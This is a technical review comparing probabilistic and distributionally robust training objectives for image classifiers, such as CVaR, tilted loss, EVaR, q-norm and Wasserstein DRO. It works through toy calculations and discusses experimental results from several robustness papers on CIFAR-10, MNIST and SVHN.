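For the toy input at ρ = 0.05, the worst 5% of perturbations consists of the 1% with a loss of 10 and another 4% with a loss of 0.1. The CVaR is

(0.01 × 10 + 0.04 × 0.1) / 0.05 = 2.08

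Setting c = 0.1 in the formula gives the same number, 0.1 + 0.01 × 9.9 / 0.05. Other tolerances, and the version of the input with a much smaller bad region, compare as follows:

| ρ | Quantile, bad region 1 in 100 | CVaR, bad region 1 in 100 | CVaR, bad region 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.298 | 0.10002 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.08 | 0.1002 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.101 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 10 | 0.102 |

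The quantile ignores any failure that fits within the tolerance. CVaR, its tightest convex bound, does count these failures, but it is not very tight, since at ρ = 0.05 it is about 20 times the quantile. CVaR gives every perturbation in the tail 1/ρ times its ordinary weight, or 20 times at this ρ, and gives those below the threshold no weight. A region with a probability of one in a million therefore gets at most 20 millionths of the total weight, so it has almost no influence on training. The q-norm does not cap a region's weight this way.

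Replacing the quantile with CVaR can change which model is best. In the two-perturbation example, CVaR at ρ = 1/2 is the larger of the two losses, 1 + |θ|. It has a single minimum at θ = 0, where both perturbations have a loss of 1. Minimising the quantile gives a loss of 0 on one perturbation and 2 on the other. So a defender who is indifferent to failures within the tolerance would prefer the quantile solution, while CVaR training penalises failures that the stated goal allows.

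Bungert and colleagues describe the difference for the 0-1 loss. If the model fails on a fraction p of perturbations, the original objective assigns a loss of 0 when p is at most ρ and 1 otherwise. CVaR assigns a loss of p/ρ, up to a maximum of 1, so the toy input's loss is 0.2 at ρ = 0.05 instead of 0. They prove that a best classifier exists for the CVaR version, but for the original objective they could prove this only by also allowing classifiers that give graded answers between the two classes. Robey and colleagues' theorems about accuracy and data requirements concern the quantile objective, not the CVaR that their algorithm minimises.

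### The training algorithm

CVaR splits training into two nested problems, much like adversarial training, but the inner one is now a search for a single number c per image. That search is convex in c whatever the network looks like, so it has no false minima. The outer problem, over θ, is as non-convex as ever. For each small batch of images, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. For each image, draw M perturbations from the prior and compute the loss at each one. (M is now a number of draws.)
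2. Find the share of these losses at or above the image's threshold c, and update c ← c − η × (1 − share/ρ), where η is a step size. The threshold rises if the share is greater than ρ and falls if it is smaller.
3. Repeat the first two steps T times, with fresh draws each time.
4. Adjust θ to reduce the average of max(ℓ(δ) − c, 0)/ρ over the last M draws. Only draws with losses above the threshold affect this step.

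The algorithm never follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation to search for a strong attack, so its only information about the tail comes from random draws.

In their appendix, Robey and colleagues report that they tried M from 1 to 20 and used 20 throughout, because more draws gave more robustness. Going beyond about ten inner steps helped little. They claim that their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training, but 20 draws and ten inner steps require 200 forward passes per image before each update. The ten-step PGD training they compare against needs about 11 forward and 11 backward passes. Any saving therefore depends on using a much smaller M or T.

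Twenty draws are also very few for a small tolerance: at ρ = 0.01, they have an 82% chance of all missing the worst 1% of perturbations. The step size of η = 1.0 for the threshold c probably adds to the problem. Suppose c starts below all 20 losses. The first update raises it by 1/ρ − 1, which is only 1 at ρ = 0.5 but 19 at ρ = 0.05 and 99 at ρ = 0.01. If no losses remain above c, each later update lowers it by 1. After ten updates at ρ = 0.05, c would still be 10 higher than it started, above nearly any loss that random noise is likely to cause, and the image would contribute nothing to the model's training step.

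Robey and colleagues report unstable training at small ρ. Curi, Levy and colleagues (2020) had similar trouble in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, where they used CVaR to train on the hardest examples in a dataset, not the hardest perturbations of one example. They found that the standard approach fails on deep networks, probably because gradients estimated from small batches vary too much. Their remedy starts with the average loss and gradually shifts towards the harder examples.

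### What the tuned value of ρ means

For their main results, Robey and colleagues chose ρ by cross-validation from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last three are strange values for a share of perturbations, which cannot exceed 1, but the researchers note that ρ can exceed 1 in practice. They also report that, "perhaps surprisingly", larger values tended to give higher ProbAcc, and suggest that instability at small ρ may be the reason.

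The algorithm still runs when ρ is above 1, even though a tail cannot contain more than the whole distribution. The share of losses above the threshold c is then always smaller than ρ, so every update lowers c. It soon drops below zero, and every draw is then included in the loss because cross-entropy is never negative. The model step reduces the plain average loss over the 20 draws, divided by ρ. This is noise augmentation with 20 draws per image and a smaller training step. At ρ = 1, the objective is also the plain average.

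The appendix lists the values tried but not the ones selected. If cross-validation picked 1 or more for a dataset, the published PRL model for that dataset is an average-case model, and its results are little evidence that concentrating on the tail helps. This would also be a problem for PRL because its main attraction is an interpretable tolerance.

### The original experiments

Robey and colleagues tested PRL on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They used a uniform prior over changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and up to 0.3 for MNIST. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a small four-layer network on MNIST.

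Besides ordinary, noise and PGD training, their baselines include the q-norm method and a tilted loss, (1/t) × log of the expected value of exp(t × ℓ(δ)), which is another soft maximum. FGSM is adversarial training with a single gradient step. TRADES and MART are adversarial methods with modified losses, and DALE is an earlier method by the same group that samples strong attacks while limiting the loss on clean images. These are the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

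| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under random perturbations | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 79.17 |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21 | 91.15 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 79.19 |
| Tilted loss | 93.19 | 89.95 | 8.93 | 84.42 | 76.46 |
| q-norm | 85.07 | 84.41 | 3.24 | 79.50 | 74.76 |
| FGSM | 84.96 | 84.65 | 43.50 | 83.76 | 82.85 |
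| PGD | 84.38 | 84.15 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.32 |
| TRADES | 80.42 | 80.25 | 48.54 | 79.38 | 78.65 |
| MART | 81.54 | 81.32 | 48.90 | 80.44 | 79.62 |
| DALE | 84.83 | 84.69 | 50.02 | 83.77 | 82.90 |
| PRL | 93.82 | 93.77 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 88.55 |

PRL keeps almost all of the ordinary model's clean accuracy and has by far the highest ProbAcc. The paper claims a lead of more than six points over every baseline at ρ = 0.01, but the gap to DALE is 5.65 points. Adversarially trained models lose very little accuracy under random perturbations. Their ProbAcc is lower mainly because their clean accuracy is about nine points or more below PRL's.

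The noise-augmentation baseline looks suspiciously weak. Although it was trained on random perturbations, it is slightly less accurate under them than the ordinary model, which was trained without them. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, noise training lowered the average loss on CIFAR-10. If PRL's selected ρ was 1 or more, PRL was also averaging over noise, and its lead of more than nine points over noise augmentation may be due to its 20 draws per image.

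The ProbAcc figures are estimated from 100 random draws per test image, so an image passes at ρ = 0.01 if the model makes at most one mistake in 100. An image with a true failure rate of 3% still passes about one time in five. Such errors affect all the models and are unlikely to explain a lead of over five points, but the test cannot measure robustness at tolerances much smaller than 1%.

On the other two datasets, PRL again comes first on ProbAcc(0.01), by smaller margins (the paper gives no MNIST result for DALE):

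| Training | SVHN clean | SVHN under PGD | SVHN ProbAcc(0.01) | MNIST clean | MNIST under PGD | MNIST ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.44 | 2.72 | 89.42 | 99.37 | 0.01 | 96.66 |
| Noise augmentation | 94.69 | 2.08 | 89.92 | 99.42 | 5.23 | 97.30 |
| q-norm | 90.32 | 18.30 | 86.12 | 99.33 | 3.91 | 98.23 |
| PGD | 91.19 | 44.89 | 83.82 | 99.16 | 94.45 | 98.34 |
| DALE | 93.85 | 51.98 | 89.19 | – | – | – |
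| PRL | 95.00 | 3.11 | 91.74 | 99.32 | 26.03 | 98.54 |

On MNIST, PRL beats PGD training by 0.2 points of ProbAcc, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images, but its adversarial accuracy is 68 points lower. On SVHN, DALE trails PRL by 2.55 points of ProbAcc and about one point of clean accuracy, but its adversarial accuracy is nearly 49 points higher. DALE looks like the better model unless the defender is sure that nobody will search for an attack.

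Robey and colleagues also measured CVaR at ρ = 0.05 on the test images, and PRL had the lowest value on all three datasets. This supports the ProbAcc results, because CVaR reflects how bad the failures are as well as how common. However, it was still measured using random draws from the training prior.

### Between average and worst case

The paper presents PRL as a bridge between the average and the worst case. Its CVaR formula does connect the two, since it equals the mean at ρ = 1 and approaches the maximum as ρ approaches zero. But in the paper's tables, the PRL model's accuracy under PGD is clearly between that of ordinary training and PGD training only on MNIST, where it is 26.03%, compared with 0.01% for ordinary training and 94.45% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the PRL model is less accurate than the ordinary one (0.71% against 1.25%), and on SVHN it is barely better.

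Robey and colleagues support their claim to connect average-case and worst-case training with a separate experiment that varies ρ. They report that as ρ falls, adversarial accuracy rises and clean accuracy drops, as the theory predicts. But they chose the models in the tables by cross-validation, and found that higher ProbAcc tended to come with larger ρ. So the main results did not come from the settings that make the model stronger against PGD, and the paper does not show a single model that does well on clean accuracy, ProbAcc and adversarial accuracy together.

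Lowering ρ also makes PRL's training harsher only up to a point. For a fixed set of M draws, the sample version of CVaR equals the highest sampled loss once ρ is 1/M or less. With 20 draws, PRL therefore trains on the worst of 20 random perturbations at ρ = 0.05, and lowering ρ further does not raise the loss on those draws. The worst of 20 is a weak attack, much like the worst of 50 that naive q-norm training used.

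## Which attackers do these objectives cover, seen as distributionally robust optimisation?

Anyone who alters an image, on purpose or by accident, produces perturbations with some probability distribution Q over Δ. A noisy camera spreads Q widely, while a person running PGD concentrates it around a few points. A defender who knew Q could minimise the expected loss under it. A defender who knows only that Q belongs to a certain set can minimise the highest expected loss that any member of the set would cause:

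minimise over θ the value of E(x,y) [ max over Q in the set of ( expected value of ℓ(δ) for δ drawn from Q ) ]

This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and the set of candidate distributions is called the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering DRO in a 1958 study of how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Ambiguity sets defined by a mean and variance tend to include implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share both. Many newer ambiguity sets contain every distribution close to some reference distribution. For attacks, the natural reference is the prior μ.

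If the set contains only μ, the objective is the plain average. If it contains every distribution on Δ, the objective is the maximum, because the attacker does best by choosing the worst perturbation. Most of the objectives in between correspond to sets of intermediate size. Kuhn and colleagues cite a theorem that explains why. Under a technical condition, any "coherent" measure of risk equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. A measure is coherent if it satisfies a short list of axioms, one of which is that adding a constant to every loss raises the risk by exactly that constant.

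### CVaR caps the attacker's concentration

The density ratio of an attack distribution at a perturbation is its density there divided by the prior's. A ratio of 20 means that the attacker tries that perturbation 20 times as often as it would occur under the prior. CVaR at tolerance ρ is the highest expected loss over all attack distributions Q whose density ratio is at most 1/ρ everywhere.

This holds because an attacker who maximises expected loss under this cap gives the highest-loss perturbations as much probability as the cap allows, then moves down the ranking until no probability is left. Since ρ × 1/ρ = 1, the probability runs out exactly when the worst fraction ρ is full, and the expected loss is the mean over that fraction. For the toy input at ρ = 0.05, the cap of 20 lets the attacker put 20% of the probability on the bad region, which has 1% under the prior. The expected loss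 is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.08, the same as the CVaR calculated before.

CVaR at ρ = 0.01 therefore covers an attacker who always attacks within a region of prior probability 1% or more, provided they choose at random inside it. An attacker who concentrates on a region of probability one in a million needs a density ratio of a million, which exceeds the cap of 100. A covered attacker can visit that region at most one time in ten thousand.

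In an image, a density-ratio cap of 100 lets the attacker depart very little from the prior. If the prior is uniform, each pixel change that the attacker restricts to the more harmful half of its range doubles the density ratio, so the attacker can restrict at most six of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker who always submits the same perturbation has an infinite density ratio, which no cap covers. But because the loss varies smoothly, coverage in practice depends on how much probability the prior gives to the harmful region around that perturbation.

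The quantile loss, which CVaR replaces in training, is the worst loss an attacker can cause if the defender first removes the worst fraction ρ of perturbations and the attacker then chooses freely among the rest. It is not a worst case over a set of distributions that contains the prior, because any such worst case is at least the average loss. At ρ = 0.05, the toy input's quantile loss is 0.1, which is below its average loss of 0.199.

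### The tilted loss charges for it

The tilted loss in the previous section's experiments comes from *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), which applied it to the examples in a dataset. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021) develop the method further in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*. Training minimises (1/t) × log of the average of exp(t × loss), and each example influences the update in proportion to exp(t × its loss). A positive t emphasises examples with high losses, which can help a model on a rare class, while a negative t reduces the influence of outliers such as mislabelled data. As t approaches zero, the objective becomes the ordinary average. Robey and colleagues apply the same formula to the perturbations of a single image, with t above zero.

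This version is also a worst case, but the attacker pays for departing from the prior instead of facing a cap:

tilted loss = max over Q of [ expected value of ℓ(δ) under Q − KL(Q‖μ)/t ]

KL(Q‖μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy, is the expected value under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to μ's. It is zero when Q equals the prior μ and grows as Q concentrates. The attacker's best Q has a density proportional to exp(t × ℓ(δ)) × μ(δ).

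For the toy input at t = 1, the direct calculation is

log( 0.99 × e^0.1 + 0.01 × e^10 ) = log 221.4 = 5.40

The worst-case form gives the same answer. The best attack distribution puts 99.5% of its probability on the bad region, so the expected loss is 9.95, the KL penalty is 4.55, and the difference is 5.40. When the bad region shrinks to one in a million, concentrating on it would increase the KL penalty more than the expected loss. The best Q therefore puts only 2% there, and the tilted loss falls to 0.12. Raising t reduces the weight on the KL penalty, so the tilted loss for this input rises to 3.1 at t = 2 and 8.6 at t = 10.

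If an attacker draws from the prior but keeps only perturbations in a region of probability p, the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from the prior. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty of log(1/p)/t from the attacker's expected loss. This partly answers Robey and colleagues' complaint that t is hard to interpret, since 1/t is the penalty per unit of KL divergence. It also shows how large t has to be. Restricting all 3,072 pixel changes to the harmful half of their range gives a KL divergence of about 2,130. If this attack raises the loss by 18, roughly what PGD did to the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Rice and colleagues' tests, the increase exceeds the penalty only when t is above about 118.

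Such values of t are hard to train with. Li and colleagues prove that, for well-behaved losses, the curvature of the tilted objective can grow in proportion to t, which forces smaller training steps. Robey and colleagues report unstable gradients at large t on deep networks. *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* (Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) instead trains on samples from a distribution that gives high probability to high-loss points close to the original image. The method's robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 matches or exceeds that of several established defences. Its objective is closely related to the tilted loss, so weak results against PGD may come from applying the exponential weighting to a handful of random draws rather than from the weighting itself.

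### Entropic value at risk sets a budget

The defender can also give the attacker a fixed KL budget. Entropic value at risk (EVaR) at tolerance ρ is the worst expected loss over every Q with KL(Q‖μ) at most log(1/ρ). The set forms a "KL ball" around the prior. Its formula uses the tilted loss:

EVaR at ρ = minimum over t > 0 of [ tilted loss at t + log(1/ρ)/t ]

One direction of this equality follows from interpreting the KL term as a penalty. No Q has an expected loss above the tilted loss plus KL(Q‖μ)/t, and inside the ball the second term is at most log(1/ρ)/t. Every t therefore gives an upper bound, and by convex duality the smallest of these bounds is exact. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) explains that the word "entropic" refers to the relative entropy in this worst-case form.

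EVaR is never lower than CVaR at the same ρ. If a density ratio is at most 1/ρ everywhere, the average of its logarithm is at most log(1/ρ), so the KL ball contains the whole CVaR set. At ρ = 0.05, the original toy input has an EVaR of 7.70 and a CVaR of 2.08.

Both sets allow an attacker to concentrate entirely on a region only if its prior probability is at least ρ. They differ in how much probability the attacker may put on a smaller region. The next table uses the toy input whose bad region is one in a million:

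| Objective | Attack distributions it covers | Probability that the worst one puts on the bad region | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The prior only | 0.0001% | 0.10001 |
| CVaR, ρ = 0.01 | Density ratio at most 100 | 0.01% | 0.101 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | All, minus the KL cost | 2% | 0.12 |
| EVaR, ρ = 0.01 | KL divergence at most 4.6 | 38% | 3.88 |
| Maximum | All | 100% | 10 |

EVaR looks far stricter than CVaR here because the loss jumps from 0.1 to 10 in a tiny region. The gap is much smaller when harm builds up gradually over many pixels. Suppose the loss rises in proportion to the number of pixel changes that fall in the harmful half of their range. A random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,536 such changes on average, out of a maximum of 3,072. The worst covered attacker raises this average to about 1,610 under CVaR at ρ = 0.01 and about 1,620 under EVaR. The KL ball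 also doesn't help much against an attack that needs all 3,072 harmful changes at once, since a covered attacker can use it only about 0.2% of the time.

Other bounds on the quantile have no ambiguity set. Li and colleagues propose a "tilted value at risk" that always lies between the quantile and EVaR, so it approximates the quantile more closely than EVaR does. But it is not coherent, so it cannot be expressed as the worst expected loss over a set of attackers.

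### Training with EVaR

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PRASS*, train image classifiers to minimise EVaR. They also replace the fixed prior with a Gaussian distribution whose parameters the algorithm adjusts towards higher losses before each model update. So their method covers a KL ball around a moving centre. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, with a 20-step PGD attack and 200 random draws per image for ProbAcc:

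| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.58 | 0.03 | 85.73 | 82.34 |
| PGD | 80.32 | 44.49 | 79.24 | 78.97 |
| Tilted loss | 89.46 | 0.01 | 80.94 | 79.06 |
| PRL, ρ = 0.01 | 88.47 | 1.07 | 81.18 | 78.67 |
| PRL, ρ = 0.1 | 90.00 | 0.02 | 84.12 | 82.07 |
| PRASS, ρ = 0.01 | 91.99 | 5.09 | 89.95 | 89.07 |

PRASS leads on ProbAcc by a wide margin and keeps its clean accuracy. Its accuracy under PGD is only 5.09%, as one would expect if the KL budget is tiny compared with the KL divergence needed to reach an attack found by search. PRASS and PRL differ in both the risk measure and the distribution of perturbations, so PRASS's lead over PRL could come from either.

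In the PRL rows, ProbAcc is lower than for ordinary training at both tolerances, whereas Robey and colleagues reported that PRL led by about five points at 0.1. The difference could arise because these PRL models used a small ρ, while the tuning of the original ones also allowed settings that reduce PRL to the plain average. One table in the PRASS paper also gives an ordinary CIFAR-100 model a ProbAcc of 50.11% at a tolerance of 0.01 and 45.30% at 0.1, which is impossible because every image that passes at the stricter tolerance must also pass at the looser one. Another table lists the same two numbers under 0.1 and 0.05, so a labelling mistake is likely.

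### The q-norm is not quite a worst case

Hölder's inequality gives the q-norm a similar form, but with weightings that need not be probability distributions. For q above 1, write s = q/(q − 1). Then

q-norm loss = max over weightings w of the expected value of w(δ) × ℓ(δ) for δ drawn from μ, where w is never negative and the expected value of w(δ)^s is at most 1

For w to be the density ratio of an attack distribution, its expected value under the prior must be 1. The constraint allows this only when w equals 1 everywhere, which makes the attack distribution the prior itself. Every other permitted weighting has total mass below 1.

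For the original toy input at q = 10, the best weighting puts 63 on the bad region and almost zero elsewhere. Its total mass is 0.63, which gives the q-norm loss of 0.63 × 10 = 6.3. This is the expected loss if the attacker hit the bad region 63% of the time and the model had no loss otherwise. As a result, the q-norm fails the coherence axiom about constants. Adding 10 to every loss would raise any worst-case expected loss by exactly 10, but it raises this q-norm from 6.3 to only 12.7.

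Taking logarithms turns the q-norm into a worst case over genuine probability distributions. The logarithm of the q-norm loss is the tilted loss of log ℓ(δ) with t = q, so

log(q-norm loss) = max over Q of [ expected value of log ℓ(δ) under Q − KL(Q‖μ)/q ]

The best Q has a density proportional to ℓ(δ)^q × μ(δ), which is the distribution at the end of Rice and colleagues' sampling path. The attacker's score is now the average logarithm of the loss rather than the average loss. Concentrating Q on a region of probability p subtracts a penalty of log(1/p)/q from this score, which is equivalent to multiplying the loss by p^(1/q), the same factor as before.

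There is also a coherent relative of the q-norm. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study ambiguity sets that limit a power mean of the density ratio. For a limit c above 1, the set contains every probability distribution whose density ratio has an s-norm of at most c. The worst expected loss over it is

minimum over η of [ η + c × ( expected value of max(ℓ(δ) − η, 0)^q )^(1/q) ]

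Only losses above the threshold η count, and the q-th power emphasises the highest of them. At q = 1, s is infinite, so c limits the largest density ratio and the formula is CVaR at ρ = 1/c. If the set is over perturbations, an attacker can concentrate fully on any region whose prior probability is at least c^(−q). With c = 100, that minimum probability is one in a hundred at q = 1, one in ten thousand at q = 2 and one in a million at q = 3. Raising q therefore lets the defender cover much rarer attacks without raising c, though the trainer still has to find them.

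### When the data distribution is uncertain instead

Most DRO research places the ambiguity set over labelled examples, not over perturbations, and uses the training set as the reference distribution. Under a limit on density ratios or KL divergence, the adversary can then only reweight the training examples. Duchi and Namkoong use this reweighting to protect subpopulations, such as speakers with minority accents in speech recognition. But reweighting images does not alter them, and *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) accordingly finds no strong theoretical link between such sets and adversarial training.

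Reweighting works over perturbations because the prior already gives the attacked images some probability. In training, though, the adversary can choose only among the few perturbations the trainer has drawn.

Wasserstein DRO lets the adversary move the data. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other, given a cost for moving each point, such as squared distance. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the limit on this distance with a price γ. For each training image x, the adversary looks for

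φ(x) = max over x′ of [ loss at x′ − γ × cost of moving x to x′ ]

The image moves only as long as the loss grows faster than the penalty for moving it. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the penalty makes the function in brackets curve downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. This avoids the many separate peaks that PGD faces, but it restricts the method to small perturbations and smooth networks. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which has a sharp corner at zero. On MNIST, they used smooth units and a γ for which 98% of the training images had a single peak. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. The model kept at least 99% clean accuracy and withstood small PGD attacks better than the PGD-trained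 model did, but it did worse than models trained with rival methods against large ones.

It also provides a certificate. With high probability, for every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the true data distribution,

expected loss ≤ γ × r + average of φ(x) over the training images + an error term

The error term shrinks as the training set grows, but it depends on the complexity of the whole class of models. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it when they plot the certificate. For a fixed set of test images, the inequality needs no error term and also bounds the average worst-case loss when an attacker may move each image at a transport cost of up to r. This is a true upper bound, unlike the result of a PGD search, but computing it reliably still requires a large γ. Because it bounds only the average, it does not guarantee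 that any particular image is safe.

### When Wasserstein DRO becomes adversarial training

Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, prove that the Wasserstein adversary is at least as strong as the usual one, which can move each image by at most ε. The Wasserstein adversary can move the whole dataset by at most ε, measured as the p-norm of the distances that the individual images move. Moving every image by at most ε satisfies this limit, so the Wasserstein adversary can make any attack that the usual one can.

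For finite p, the adversary can also move some images further than others. With 100 images, ε = 0.1 and p = 2, it can leave 99 images alone and move the remaining one by 1.0, which is ten times ε. As p grows, large moves use up more of the budget. At p = ∞ no image can move further than ε, and the objective is the same as in adversarial training. In the objectives built on a prior, images don't share a budget, because each image has its own attacker with the same limit.

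In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST experiments, training against a stronger adversary did not produce a more robust model. Ordinary adversarial training with several gradient steps was the best defence against an attacker that also used several gradient steps. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have reached the optimum, or that the model may have lost some resistance to ordinary attacks to withstand the stronger adversary.

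### A short list of named attacks

Sometimes a defender has only a list of attacks, such as random noise, rotation and PGD, and no density over Δ. Each attack has an average loss over the dataset. A weighted average of these losses assumes fixed frequencies for the attacks, so it is the plain average objective with a prior over the list. Group DRO minimises the highest of these average losses, which equals the worst weighted average over all possible frequencies.

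Suppose the three losses are 1, 1 and 2, and a change to the model would make them 0.6, 0.6 and 2.5. The change would improve the average training objective, because the equally weighted average would fall from 1.33 to 1.23. It would worsen the group DRO objective, because the highest loss would rise from 2 to 2.5. The equally weighted average also depends on how the defender compiles the list. Adding five slight variants of rotation would give rotation six of the eight equal weights but barely change the highest loss.

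Group DRO still covers a weaker attacker than one who can choose a different attack for each image. If noise fools the model only on one half of the images and rotation only on the other, each attack causes a 50% error rate, so the worst-group error is also 50%. An attacker who picks the right attack for each image succeeds every time. Under any of these objectives, attacks missing from the list get no weight.

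### Combining the forms

*Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents robust statistics, DRO and adversarial training within one framework. In this framework, a system is robust if its loss stays below a chosen level for every permitted value of some uncertain factor, and if a small change in that factor changes the loss only slightly. The uncertain factor is the perturbation in adversarial training and a probability distribution in DRO.

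*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) studies ambiguity sets based on OT-regularised divergences, where OT is optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. The adversary can reweight the data towards vulnerable images and also alter the images themselves, and both changes count towards the divergence.

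## How is a fixed distribution of perturbations chosen, and how much does it matter?

Every objective between the average and the maximum needs a prior μ, which the method doesn't supply. Bungert and colleagues call these distributions "user-chosen". Their standard example is uniform over a ball of radius ε around the image, and most experiments so far have used a uniform distribution over a box of pixel changes. For images, a uniform distribution makes strong assumptions about what the perturbations look like, even though it may sound like the choice that assumes least.

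### What a uniform draw looks like

In a d-dimensional ball of radius r, a fraction s^d of the volume lies within distance sr of the center. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and 0.999^3072 is about 5%, so about 95% of points drawn uniformly from the ball land in the outermost thousandth of the radius. They are also almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, which explains the factor of 55 in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem.

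Uniform draws from the box, where each pixel value can change by up to ε, are similarly concentrated. Their length is about √(d/3) × ε, or 32ε, and nearly all fall within 2% of that. A uniform prior therefore produces noise of nearly constant strength, with hardly any mild perturbations. Gaussian noise of the same variance has nearly the same range of lengths, so the choice between the two matters less than it seems to.

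Such noise rarely crosses a decision boundary, even a close one. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, show that if a linear boundary lies at distance r, uniform noise in the box crosses it with probability at most

exp( −r² / (2ε²) )

At r = 5ε, this is less than four in a million. But if the boundary depends equally on all pixel values, an attacker can cross it by changing each value by 5ε/55, which is less than one grey level when ε is 8/255.

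### Uniform over what?

Whether a distribution is uniform depends on how the defender describes the perturbations. Suppose lighting can multiply an image's brightness by anything from 1/4 to 4, and the model fails whenever brightness falls below half. Under a uniform prior over the multiplier, the failure probability is 0.25/3.75, or 6.7%. Photographers measure light in stops, where one stop doubles or halves it. Under a uniform prior over stops, from −2 to 2, the failure probability is 25%. At ρ = 0.1, the image passes only under the first prior, even though the model and the range of lighting are the same.

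If a perturbation a can also be described by s = g(a), a prior uniform in s has a density proportional to |g′(a)| in a. The sampling method matters even for a ball. If a trainer picks a random direction and then a length uniformly between zero and the radius, half of the draws are shorter than half the radius. Under a prior uniform over the ball's volume in 3,072 dimensions, the chance of such a draw is 2^(−3072), or about 10^(−925).

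Rotating an image through every angle from −10 to 10 degrees traces a curve through the space of pixel values. A curve has no volume, so a uniform prior over pixel changes gives rotations zero probability. Pixel noise also has zero probability under a uniform prior over angles. Passing at ρ = 0.01 under one of these priors therefore implies nothing about passing under the other.

This is a real advantage of worst-case training, because the highest loss over a set is the same however one describes the set.

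### Measuring the environment

The obvious way to justify a prior is to measure the perturbations that occur where the model will run. For sensor noise, an engineer can photograph a still scene many times and subtract the average image from each photo. If the remaining errors come from many small independent causes, a Gaussian should fit them well. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so it suits errors that are mostly tiny but occasionally large. Both distributions will fit poorly with a single scale for the whole image if the noise grows with brightness, as noise from the random arrival of light does. The engineer can also measure how far installed cameras tilt to model geometric changes, and use weather records to estimate how often to expect fog.

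Many experimenters use a standard list of common corruptions, which are far more realistic than uniform pixel noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which tests image classifiers on such corruptions rather than on worst-case attacks. But a plain average over such a list is also a prior. It weights each kind of corruption by how many entries it has in the list, not by how often it occurs in a particular camera's images.

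The defender also has to decide how strong each kind of perturbation should be. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) finds that classification performance varies widely between types when their strengths are matched by mean squared pixel error, so it sets the strengths by how much they reduce accuracy. That makes comparisons between types fairer, but the strengths are then based on the effect on a classifier rather than on anything measured in the environment.

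### Learning the distribution from pairs

Some changes are too complicated to write as a formula, even when examples are easy to collect. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) uses a conditional variational autoencoder to learn the distribution from pairs of images, one of which is an altered version of the other. The encoder turns a pair into a short code z that describes the alteration, and the decoder rebuilds the altered image from the original and z. Another network takes only the original and predicts a Gaussian distribution of plausible codes. Training penalises reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution of codes and the predicted one.

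The model can then produce a new alteration of the image by drawing a code from the predicted Gaussian and decoding it. Wong and Kolter cut the Gaussian off at a chosen radius. The codes inside that radius define the perturbation set Δ, and the truncated Gaussian defines the prior μ. In the corruption experiments, they took the radii from the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes of real altered images, so the data also helped determine the size of the set.

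Wong and Kolter propose two tests of how well a set of perturbations fits real altered images. For worst-case training, the set should contain a close match to each real altered image. For average-case training, random draws from the set should also be close to that image. With image corruptions on CIFAR-10, the error of the best match was 0.005 and the expected error of a random draw was 0.029. With real changes of lighting, the figures were 0.006 and 0.049. Wong and Kolter also prove bounds on both errors, but the bound for random draws includes a constant that depends exponentially on the radius, so the measurements are probably better evidence.

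The corruption experiment used 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion at the highest severity, and held back three more for testing. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | 12 training corruptions | 3 held-out corruptions | Search within the learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| Real corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned prior | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
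| Adversarial, learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, box of pixel changes | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 23.6 |

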